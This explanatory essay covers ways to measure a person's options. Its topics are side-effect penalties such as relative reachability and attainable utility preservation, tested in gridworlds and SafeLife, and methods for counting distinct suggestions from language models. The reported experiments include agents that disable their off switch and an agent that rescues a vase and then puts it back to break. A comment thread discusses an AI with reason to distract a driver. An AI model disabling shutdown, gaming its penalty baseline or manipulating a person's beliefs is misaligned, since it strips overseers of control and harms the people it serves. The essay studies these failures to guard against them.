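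Human categories have other sources, including language, upbringing and past commitments. We can't derive them from a person's current explicit values, yet they carry systematic information about what has mattered to that person. People don't always revise their categories when their values change, which may be sensible because revision takes effort and values sometimes change back. Aronowitz concludes that the categories are part of valuing. On this view, Masha is ambivalent about her old way of life, and she could resolve the conflict by changing her categories or reconsidering her explicit values.

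The weakest step is from saying that Masha's categories carry information about her values to saying that they are part of her values. An old timetable on her fridge might reveal her former routine and influence her plans without being something she values. Aronowitz also knows of no study that has tested whether people's former values persist in their categories as Masha's do. But even if her categories are only a habit, they affect what she chooses, and an assistant that replaces them with its own will change her choices without offering her anything new.

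Copying a person's categories would be a mistake too. In another of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza, who cares about birds, is choosing between single-pane and double-pane windows. He picks double-pane, which is slightly safer for birds on average. He knows that visible coatings make a much bigger difference, but he doesn't think to compare windows by coating. An assistant that adopted his categories would make sure he could choose between one pane and two, but might let the last coated window sell out. The assistant should point out the coatings, because they matter more by Hamza's own standards.

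That advice is easy to justify because Hamza already cares about birds. Zaid's case is harder. He doesn't care about birds at first, but he often makes plans with a brother who does, and he gradually picks up his brother's categories. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid a reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to start caring about birds, but is unsure whether others will find that intuitive. Someone who plans every afternoon with an AI could pick up its categories in the same way. Their answers would then increasingly agree with the AI's list of options, but this would be poor evidence that the list had originally been right for them.

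## Penalising the loss of particular options

Whichever categories an assistant uses, a single total of a person's options hides which ones remain. Suppose an assistant cancels the pool place in the mixed set and books a cinema seat instead. The person still has three venues, and if the cinema is as different from the café and the library as the pool was, a score that accounts for similarity also stays the same. Neither measure reflects the loss of the pool to someone who was planning to swim.

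Krakovna and colleagues object to penalising an AI for reducing empowerment because empowerment can stay the same when the AI makes one state unreachable and a different one reachable, so the penalty misses the loss. Their alternative, relative reachability, counts the loss for each state separately, and a gain in one state never offsets a loss in another.

Some swaps are improvements, and this person might have preferred the cinema. An assistant that doesn't know which option the person prefers still has a reason to favour the one that was already available, because the person may have made plans around it.

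### Relative reachability

The penalty compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$, such as the state the world would be in if the AI had done nothing:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states, and $R(x;s)$ is the reachability of state $s$ from state $x$. If we ignore delay and nothing depends on chance, $R$ is 1 when the AI can get from $x$ to $s$ and 0 when it can't. The penalty is then the share of all states that the AI could reach from the baseline but can't reach now.

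Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases, in which the AI's task is to do nothing. There are four states: both vases intact, only vase 1 broken, only vase 2 broken, and both broken. With both intact, the AI can reach all four. Breaking vase 1 leaves only two reachable, the current state and the one with both broken, so the penalty is 1/2.

Now suppose vase 2 is broken in the baseline and the AI has broken vase 1 instead. The AI can no longer reach the state with only vase 2 broken, so the penalty is 1/4. Empowerment would show no loss, because two states are reachable in either case, which makes it one bit.

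Averaging over states makes each further broken vase count for less. Ten vases, each either intact or broken, have 1,024 possible states. Breaking the first vase makes half of these unreachable, and breaking the second removes a further quarter. Breaking the tenth removes only one state, or about 0.1% of the total, so an AI that has already broken nine vases has very little reason to spare the last one.

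The penalty also covers only outcomes the AI itself can bring about. If a robot tidies someone's medicine onto a shelf that only the robot can reach, the penalty is zero, because the robot can always bring the medicine down again.

### Choosing a baseline

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines on small grids, and each of the two simpler ones led to a distinctive mistake.

The first baseline is the starting state. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Once the person eats it, the AI can't return to any state that contains the sushi. The AI learned to avoid this loss by taking the sushi off the belt.

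The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the AI had never acted. This baseline removes the AI's reason to stop the person eating the sushi, because the person would have eaten it anyway. But in another grid, the AI earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the AI is penalised for as long as the vase is intact. It learned to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back to break.

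The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is what would have happened if the AI had done nothing at the latest step only. The AI is penalised once for each action, so it gains nothing by undoing a rescue. Some actions, like putting a vase on the belt, can have delayed effects, so the method simulates both situations forward with the AI inactive and compares them over time.

The table gives the results for relative reachability with a discount for delay.

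| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | Takes it off | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Vase on a belt | Rescues it | Rescues it, then puts it back | Rescues it |
| Box near a corner | Avoids the corner | Avoids the corner | Avoids the corner |
| Off switch | Leaves it alone | Disables it | Not run |

The box test is the reason for comparing states one by one. The AI has to push a box out of its way, and whichever way it pushes, it can't restore the original position exactly. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the AI can get back to the baseline, is at its maximum for both pushes, so the AI took the shorter route, which wedged the box in a corner. Relative reachability penalises the corner more, because a box stuck there makes many more states unreachable.

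Stepwise inaction has its own weakness when doing nothing is dangerous. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an AI is driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. The AI receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill is compared with a crash.

### The vase and the cabinet

These grids were small and contained little irrelevant detail. To see how such detail affects the average, imagine a room with a vase and a cabinet of ten on-off switches. The vase is either intact or broken, and the cabinet is either open or permanently locked. Locking the cabinet freezes the switches. The switches have $2^{10}=1{,}024$ settings, so the room has $2\times2\times1{,}024=4{,}096$ states, and at the start a robot can reach all of them.

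If the robot breaks the vase, it loses the 2,048 states with an intact vase, a penalty of 50%. If it locks the cabinet, only two states remain, one with the vase intact and one with it broken, so it loses 4,094 of 4,096 states, a penalty of 99.95%. A robot that had to do one or the other would break the vase, even if nobody cared what the switches did.

The order of events matters too. Once the cabinet is locked, breaking the vase removes just one more state, which adds about 0.02%.

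A designer can reverse the ranking without changing the room, by describing the vase in more detail. If the model records $k$ places where an intact vase could stand, but only one broken state, breaking the vase loses $k/(k+1)$ of the states. Locking the cabinet loses 2,047 in every 2,048, whatever $k$ is. Breaking the vase therefore gets the larger penalty once $k$ exceeds 2,047.

### Three repairs

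Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people value access to some states much more than others. In the room, putting all the weight on states with an intact vase raises the penalty for breaking it from 50% to 100%.

Weighting states can't make the switches unimportant, though. If the weights treat all 1,024 settings alike, each setting has 1/1,024 of the total weight. Locking the cabinet keeps at most one setting, so it loses at least 99.9% of the total. The penalty for losing the vase can therefore match the penalty for locking the cabinet, but it can't be ten times as large. This is because a state describes everything at once, so weighting it doesn't specify which of its details matter.

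Another suggestion is to average over representative states instead of all of them. This would also save a lot of computation, since relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, and this one room has nearly 17 million pairs. But a random sample would have roughly the same proportions as the full list, so it would give about the same penalties.

Choosing the sample by hand works only in some situations. Suppose the designer picks four states, one for each combination of vase and lock, all with the switches off. Breaking the vase now makes two of the four unreachable, and so does locking the cabinet. But if someone turns on a single switch before the robot locks the cabinet, all four become unreachable and the penalty is 100%.

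The most promising repair is in an appendix, where Krakovna and colleagues define a version of reachability that gives partial credit for getting close:

$$R_\delta(x;s)=\max_\pi\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb E\left[e^{-\delta(x_t^\pi,\,s)}\right]$$

Here $x_t^\pi$ is the state the AI is in after following policy $\pi$ from $x$ for $t$ steps, and $\delta$ is a distance between states. Solow and Polasky used the same exponential to turn distances between species into similarities. If the AI can't reach $s$, it gets credit for the most similar state in which it can settle.

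This solves the problem of the room if the distances are sensible. Suppose breaking the vase reduces the similarity of two states to 0.1, while each switch, and the lock, adds a distance of 0.01. The penalty for breaking the vase is then 45%, because similarity falls from 1 to 0.1 for half of the target states. The penalty for locking the cabinet is about 5%. But small distances still add up, and with about 120 switches, locking the cabinet would again get the larger penalty.

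The penalty also helps with near-duplicates, up to a point. Suppose someone can choose among five café tables, the library and the pool, with the usual similarities of 0.9 between tables and 0.1 between venues. If we apply the penalty to the person's own options, then before dividing by the number of targets, the penalty is 0.1 for losing one table and 0.9 for losing the pool. That seems right, because another table is a good substitute for the lost one and nothing else is a good substitute for the pool.

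But if the whole café closes, no table is left to substitute for the others. Each of the five targets falls from 1 to 0.1, for a total penalty of 4.5, five times the penalty for losing the pool. If the café had fifty tables, the penalty would be 45. By contrast, maximum diversity would fall by 0.74 if the café closed and 0.67 if the pool closed. Similarity-based reachability accounts for whether each lost target has a good substitute, but not for whether the lost targets were substitutes for each other.

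### From states to reward functions

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a different basis for the penalty, called attainable utility preservation. A designer may give an AI the wrong reward function and correct it later, but the correction is useless if the AI has already broken something it needs to pursue the right goal. So the AI should preserve its ability to do well at many other goals, in the hope that this also preserves its ability to do well at the right one.

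The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to the task reward $R$. The AI then maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the AI could expect to collect under auxiliary function $i$, discounted for delay, if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that reward as well as possible. Breaking a vase lowers $Q_i$ for every auxiliary function that rewards having the vase. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary function for each state, which pays 1 for getting there.

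The formula also penalises any change in the AI's abilities, including gains. Suppose the AI will be shut down unless it disables its off switch. Disabling the switch increases its ability to earn almost any reward, so a penalty on losses alone would do nothing to prevent it.

That choice is a problem if we apply the formula to a person's options, because the formula would penalise opening a new pool just as it would penalise closing one. Krakovna and colleagues similarly warn that penalising all changes can hinder desirable ones.

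Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small grids. In four of them, the AI had to reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The fifth was the test with the vase on the belt.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
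| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility preservation | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, penalising only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The same, with the inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The same, with the starting state as baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The full method passed every test and relative reachability failed two, but the last three rows show that those failures came from the baseline and from counting only losses. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses the stepwise baseline and penalises every change. The tests therefore support those two design choices, but don't show whether reward functions are a better basis for the penalty than states.

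The auxiliary functions assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. Although none described the side effect to avoid, five were enough to prevent it in the grid with the crate. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal is closely linked to the ability to achieve others. If so, a designer could protect the ability to achieve the right goal without knowing anything about that goal.

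### What random rewards count

This result seems to have depended on the grid, judging by the vase and the cabinet. Suppose each auxiliary function again gives every state a random number between 0 and 1, and a patient robot goes to the best state it can reach and stays there. The largest of $n$ such numbers averages $n/(n+1)$. With all 4,096 states available, the best one averages 0.99976. Breaking the vase leaves 2,048 states and lowers that average to 0.99951, a loss of about 0.0002. Locking the cabinet leaves two states and lowers it to 0.667, a loss of 0.333.

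The penalty for locking the cabinet is therefore about 1,365 times the penalty for breaking the vase, compared with twice under relative reachability. Nearly every random goal has an excellent substitute among the states where the vase is broken, because so many switch settings remain. A crate wedged in the corner of a small grid removes a much larger part of what the AI can do, so testing a few random goals is likely to detect it.

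Drawing the random rewards another way gives a very different answer. Suppose each auxiliary function gives a random weight between $-1$ and 1 to each of the room's twelve features: the vase, the lock and the ten switches. Breaking the vase permanently fixes the value of one feature, and locking the cabinet fixes the values of eleven. Each fixed feature adds 0.25 to the penalty on average, so locking the cabinet gets 11 times the penalty of breaking the vase. A designer could also write just two auxiliary functions, one that rewards an intact vase and one that rewards an open cabinet, and the two actions would then get the same penalty.

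| Method | Penalty for locking the cabinet, as a multiple of the penalty for breaking the vase |
|---|---|
| Similarity-based reachability, with the distances above | 0.12 |
| One reward for the vase and one for the cabinet | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 2 |
| A random weight for every feature | 11 |
| A random reward for every state | 1,365 |

The answers for the same room differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. Using reward functions instead of states still requires a counting rule, and the distribution of reward functions becomes that rule.

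A penalty for losing particular options can avoid depending on how finely the model divides places into states. A reward for being in the library is the same whether the model treats the library as one place or four desks. If each state instead gets its own random reward, the penalty does depend on the division. Suppose these rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With three venues, closing the pool lowers the expected best reward from 3/4 to 2/3, a loss of 1/12. If the library is split into four desks, the same closure lowers it from 6/7 to 5/6, a loss of only 1/42.

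### Is world state the wrong thing to measure?

Posting as TurnTrout (2019), Turner argues in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that an event's impact on a person is the change in their ability to get what they want, and that the basic mistake is to measure changes in the world at all. Turner starts from what makes an event feel important to someone. Losing your keys can matter a great deal, though it barely changes the state of the world. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change the state of the universe enormously, but it wouldn't matter to us.

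Turner also objects that relative reachability depends on an ontology, meaning the kinds of thing an agent takes the world to contain. Someone has to choose a sensible way to describe states and a good measure of the distance between them. Attainable utility, by contrast, works with almost any description that can represent what the person cares about.

This is a persuasive account of why people care about some changes and ignore others. It handles the room easily, since a person with no use for the switches loses nothing when the cabinet is locked. But the argument relies on the person's own utility function, which the AI doesn't know. The method has to substitute other utility functions, and if these are drawn at random over states, it depends on how those states are described at least as much as relative reachability does.

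A commenter on TurnTrout's post, riceissa, raised a similar worry. To judge impact in this sense, an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values and of how people divide up the world. Once it had that, it isn't clear what a separate measure of impact would add. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, replied that the penalty may not need to be nearly as accurate as a full objective. Maximising a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic, while using one to decide what to preserve would probably cause a smaller error.

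Barnett's reply seems right for small errors. In the room, an auxiliary function that assigns the vase a slightly wrong value would still protect it. The error with the random rewards is of a different kind, because almost all the protection they provide goes to the switches.

johnswentworth also objected that people's goals can refer to things that don't exist. Someone may want to make ghosts happy, and an AI that preserves how well that person expects to do has a reason to preserve their belief in ghosts. Turner agreed, and added the example of a driver who would realise, after a little more thought, that the car is heading for a cliff. Realising this would lower the driver's estimate of what they can achieve, so the AI would have a reason to distract them. Turner concluded that the theory isn't ready to serve as an explicit objective, and that attainable utility preservation avoids this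 problem by penalising an AI for catastrophically reducing people's power, without trying to increase that power.

Other readers defended measures based on states. One replied to *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that a useful agent's representation already fits what matters, so measuring change in it would work without further effort. Such an agent ignores the air it displaces as it moves, but represents people in detail if they could affect its plans. Such a measure would rule out the worst cases, like counting every arrangement of air molecules. But a representation that suits the agent's task may still not suit the people around it. For example, a robot that maintains the switches needs to track all ten, but may have no reason to record that the vase was a gift.

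Another reply is that concepts such as "vase" keep their meaning when people change their ontology, because people translate them into the new terms. They do, but translation doesn't preserve the count. Even if we translate "the library" perfectly into "one of these four desks", an average over states will give the library four times as many entries as before.

Kaj Sotala's comment points to a middle position, in which people group states by what they can do from them. Money fifty steps to your left or right counts as "within reach", while money on the moon or at Alpha Centauri counts as "out of reach". Moving the money within a group changes nothing that matters. A penalty defined on groups like these would ignore the switches, but forming the groups would require knowing what the person wants to do.

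### Tests in a larger world

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved attainable utility preservation from grids with dozens of states to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells in certain places or removing red ones. Its side-effect score measured how much it disturbed patterns of green cells, which did not count towards its reward.

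There were too many states to give each one a random reward. Instead, the agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network then learned to compress each view of the grid into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The table compares the result with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
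|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, no random spawning | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones spawn at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The agent caused fewer side effects in all four tasks, with no loss of reward in three of them. A cruder method, which penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value, protected the green cells better in two of the tasks. But it consistently earned less reward, and usually earned none in the task with random spawning.

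The results gave less support to the hope that almost any random reward would work. In one variant, the auxiliary reward was a random combination of the values in a shrunken image of the grid. This variant reduced side effects by 48% in the task with random spawning, but only slightly in most of the others, and not at all when the agent was removing red cells. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one gave worse results, which surprised Turner and colleagues because adding more had helped in the small grids. They suspected that destroying a pattern lowers the value of most goals at once, so one goal can represent many, but they left open why adding more auxiliary rewards made the results worse.

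In effect, the network that compressed the images determined the counting rule. It had to reduce each screen to one number, so it kept some differences between screens and discarded the rest, without anyone choosing which. That worked reasonably well for green cells, but the network had no information about what anyone valued and could just as easily have discarded a difference that mattered.

### Whose abilities?

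These experiments all measured the AI's own abilities. Protecting those abilities is at best an indirect way to protect a person's. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes that attainable utility preservation penalises changes in what the agent can do, and contrasts it with proposals that use another agent's prospects or an estimate of a person's empowerment.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary rewards with scores from overseers, such as smaller models. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) sets out five objectives in strict order of priority, which include deferring to people, telling the truth, and a version of the penalty based on the agent's beliefs. But according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side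 effects of language-model agents in evaluation rather than in training.

An experiment in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the AI's abilities can differ from a person's. Its setting comes from a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. An agent on a grid earns reward for reaching a goal quickly and can smash vats along the way. A penalty based on random rewards discourages smashing vats, and a second term rewards the agent for improving the situation of anyone else on the grid.

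| Agent's objective | Vats left intact, nobody trapped | Vats left intact, person trapped | Person rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 3.8% | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Reach the goal, with the side-effect penalty | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| The same, with the term for others | 99.2% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The first agent rescued the person by accident, because the vat was on its shortest route. With the penalty, the agent left the vat intact with the person inside, because it was penalised for smashing the vat but not for leaving the person there.

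Adding the term for others solved this without making the agent careless about empty vats. The term applied the agent's own estimates of how good each position was to the other person's position. The agent could tell that being in a vat was bad because it also got stuck when it walked into one. Such estimates would be much less useful to a robot that can reach a high shelf and is judging whether its owner can get the medicine there.

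## Counting distinct suggestions from language models

A gridworld comes with a list of states, but a language model produces text, and almost any two texts differ somewhere. If someone asks a model for ten ways to spend a free afternoon, a count of different texts gives ten even if every suggestion is the same plan in different words.

### Suggestions are not options

A list of suggestions also differs from the set of options a person has. In practice, a suggestion adds an option only if the person can follow it and wouldn't have thought of it alone. Suggesting a swim adds no option if the person already knows about the pool or if the pool has closed.

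The number of distinct suggestions therefore measures how much an assistant brings to someone's attention, while reachability measures what the person could do. The two measures differ less for people who get most of their ideas from an assistant, because they may never go to the pool if the assistant never mentions it.

### Four ways to count texts

The oldest approach measures how many words and phrases two texts share, which gives a graded similarity. *The Vendi Score* (2022) used such a measure to compare photo captions. The captions five people wrote for each photo scored an average of 4.88 out of 5. Captions a model produced by searching for the most probable ones scored about 3. But all five people were describing the same picture, so their high score probably reflects differences in wording more than in content.

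Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, instead put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. This is a partition. Their method samples several answers from a model, uses a smaller model to test each implication, and adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. If $p(c\mid x)$ is the total probability of meaning $c$ for question $x$, the semantic entropy is

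$$SE(x)=-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\ln p(c\mid x)$$

In their example, a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94, or an effective number of about 2.6. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, lowers the entropy to 0.33 and the effective number to about 1.4.

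Semantic entropy is meant to show when a model is unsure of its facts. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses it to detect arbitrary, incorrect answers. It groups answers that imply each other, a test that suits short factual answers but can be too strict for longer ones. In an example from *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024), two accurate descriptions of heating ice fail the test because they present the information in a different order. Each missed implication creates an extra group, and *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this inflates the entropy.

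*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this standard and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. To count a model's distinct answers, they use it to compare each new answer with a random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The count can depend on the order of the answers, because an answer may match one member of a group but not another.

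The Vendi Score doesn't require sorting texts into groups. Researchers usually apply it to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. For $n$ texts, it divides the matrix of pairwise similarities by $n$ and calculates the Hill number at $q=1$, using the resulting matrix's eigenvalues as the weights. The score's absolute size depends on the embedding model, so *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems only when the same model produced all the embeddings.

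### The café set in words

Suppose an assistant offers one of two lists. The first has five suggestions for the café: take a book, order the cake, sit by the window, bring a friend, or try the new tea. The second suggests the café, the library and the pool.

No suggestion on either list implies another, so grouping by mutual implication gives 5 groups for the first list and 3 for the second. The Vendi Score requires similarities, so suppose they are 0.9 between any two café suggestions and 0.7 between any two venues. The first list then has one eigenvalue of 0.92 and four of 0.02, and the second has one of 0.8 and two of 0.1.

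| List | Groups by mutual implication | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| Café with five different details | 5 | 1.48 |
| Café, library and pool | 3 | 1.89 |

The two methods rank the lists in opposite orders. Mutual implication makes the same mistake as the plain count, because "take a book" and "order the cake" mean different things. The Vendi Score ranks the lists correctly here, but it rises slowly as near-duplicates are added, so 29 café suggestions would score higher than the three venues.

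Its values are also hard to interpret, because answers that express different ideas can still have a high similarity. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this in real answers. Pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity between 0.70 and 0.72, which matches the figure of 0.7 for different venues. Answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and usually a length, which all raise their similarity. If every pair has a similarity of 0.7, ten different ideas have a Vendi Score of only 3.2, so a low score doesn't show that a model produced few different ideas.

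### Do people agree with the counts?

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) gives the best direct comparison of these methods. Eleven people read 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers, covering seven kinds of task, and judged whether a user would find the two answers in a pair meaningfully different. Embedding distance had a correlation of 0.78 with the majority verdict, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.63 for word overlap and 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier, even though the classifier was trained to make this judgment. The classifier did worst, at 0.13, on requests with several correct answers, like naming a Spanish-speaking country.

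Jain and colleagues got much better results by telling a language model which differences matter for each kind of task. Two riddles differ if their creative elements differ, while two answers to an underspecified factual question differ if they name different facts. With these instructions, models reached correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. However, the researchers also told the models the correct task type for every prompt, which an assistant would have to work out.

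Embeddings did less well in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Three people rated each of 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning on a five-point scale. Similarity between embeddings of the whole answers correlated with their ratings at 0.42, compared with 0.54 for word overlap. Using the same embedding model to match the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation to 0.61. An embedding of the whole answer seems to capture mainly the topic, which the two answers share.

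| Method | Type | Comparison with human judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Graded | 105 pairs, same or different (Jain and colleagues) | Correlation 0.63 |
| | | 90 pairs, rated for meaning (Qiu and colleagues) | Correlation 0.54 |
| Mutual implication | Partition | 300 answers to factual questions (Kuhn and colleagues) | 92.7% and 95.5% on two sets of questions |
| Interchangeable for a user | Partition | 100 pairs not used in training (Zhang and colleagues) | 79% in the main text, 71% in an appendix |
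| | | 105 pairs, same or different (Jain and colleagues) | Correlation 0.60 |
| Embedding similarity | Graded | 105 pairs, same or different (Jain and colleagues) | Correlation 0.78 |
| | | 90 pairs, rated for meaning (Qiu and colleagues) | Correlation 0.42 |

Mutual implication has the best percentages, but they come from the easiest material, since people rarely disagree about whether two short answers name the same city. The figures for embeddings come from tests of the similarities that go into a Vendi Score, not of the score itself. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) comes closest to testing a whole set. In that paper, a diversity measure based on sentence embeddings correlated at 0.80 with human labels for sets of responses.

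People don't fully agree on what counts as a different idea either. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), two annotators judged whether two correct solutions to a maths problem used the same approach, and agreed on 80% of 80 pairs. The people in the study by Jain and colleagues agreed 90% of the time overall but only 74% on creative writing. So for open-ended suggestions, part of the error in any automatic count reflects this disagreement between people.

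### How many different answers do models give?

Zhang and colleagues gave 20 models 1,100 prompts with many good answers, such as requests for a riddle or a car recommendation, and sampled ten answers to each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers out of ten, and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Small models did better. The smallest Llama model averaged 6.74, and the largest averaged 3.20. In one example, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota all five times, while eight people named eight different cars. But when the researchers asked for a different answer each time and showed the models their earlier answers, three leading models roughly matched the variety of the eight people, so they could produce other answers but rarely gave them first.

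These models are now old. In the widest recent survey, *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, including some as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and also to "pick a word". Each model answered each prompt eight times. One-word answers avoid most of the difficulty of grouping similar answers, because two answers are the same if the words match.

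"Oak" made up 95% of the trees named, and "hammer" made up 95% of the tools. For 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When the models could give any English word, they gave "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh also compared the models with people in 14 categories, giving each model one vote. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people. The comparison is rough because the people were American undergraduates around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, and only their first answers counted.

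The results of even this simple test depend on the prompt. Diamond made up 30% of the answers to a request for a gemstone but 88% of the answers to a request for "a precious stone". Asking 44 of the models for an unusual fruit raised the number of different fruits from 4 to 12, but durian and rambutan together made up 78% of the answers.

It is harder to tell whether longer answers are equally alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that models repeat themselves and also resemble one another. In its best-known example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor involving time, and the paper described their answers as forming two clusters, one around a river and the other around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and found one dominant idea and many rare ones. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% included the river and 13.6% included the weaver.

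Some of those responses offered several metaphors. Counting every metaphor in every response gives an effective number of 6.23 metaphors, while counting only the 617 responses that settled on one gives 1.86. The higher figure seems more relevant to a user who reads all the options, and the lower one to a user whose assistant picks for them.

Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that an embedding measure can rise much more than a count of ideas. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of how many directions the embeddings varied in. The effective number of ideas, based on ideas a language model identified from the text alone, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, and the increase was not statistically significant.

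Whether models are becoming more alike also depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues compared five families of models released from 2024 to 2026, using 25 measures of content, wording and layout. Newer models repeated themselves more on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but different models became less alike on 14 of 21. In Parikh's one-word test, newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tended to give more conventional answers, while some of the latest Claude models moved away from the consensus. So a person who wants more ideas may benefit from asking a second model, though probably not if they are asking for a one-word answer such as the name of a tree.

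### Writing only the predictable part

An assistant can also leave decisions to the person without listing alternatives. Ellis and colleagues' programming assistant does this by writing the predictable parts of a program and then stopping.

To make the training data, they take a finished program and cut it at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of the text that really came next, one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The method keeps the longest continuation that satisfies

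$$-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid\ell_{1:n})<\eta$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the program so far, $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$ is the next $i$ tokens, $\hat\pi$ is the language model's estimate, and $\eta$ is a threshold in bits. The assistant learns to write that continuation and stop.

Suppose the threshold is 4 bits and the next three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9. Together they contribute 0.38 bits. The fourth token, which determines the sorting method, has a probability of 0.05. It would add 4.32 bits and bring the total to 4.70, above the threshold. The continuation therefore ends after the third token, and the programmer chooses the sorting method.

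The link to empowerment, the information a person's actions carry about what happens later, starts from a bound. The programmer's next token can't carry more information about the future text than the token itself contains:

$$I(\ell^{H}_{n+1};\ell^{+}\mid\ell_{1:n})\le H(\ell^{H}_{n+1}\mid\ell_{1:n})$$

where $\ell^{H}_{n+1}$ is the programmer's next token and $\ell^{+}$ is the future text. If the token is easy to predict, the right-hand side is small, so the programmer gives up little influence by letting the assistant write it. Using the bound in practice requires two more assumptions. The language model's probabilities have to resemble the programmer's own, and the one continuation in the data has to stand in for an average over everything the programmer might have written.

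The argument covers what the assistant should write better than where it should stop, because a token's predictability is an unreliable sign of how much it matters. Whether a variable will be named "total" or "amount" can be hard to predict, but the program does the same thing either way. The two versions still count as different futures because the state here is the text of the program. A predictable choice can matter a great deal, such as the order in which a program sorts. If most programs sort from smallest to largest, the assistant will write that, even for a programmer who wanted the reverse and may not notice.

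Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant on solutions to 4,138 competitive programming problems, all written by another language model, Gemma 3. They then tested it with 18 programmers. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes each with the trained assistant and a comparison assistant, in random order. Neither the programmers nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. Both were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but the comparison assistant had no extra training and stopped after at most 20 tokens.

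| | Trained assistant | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Programmers who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
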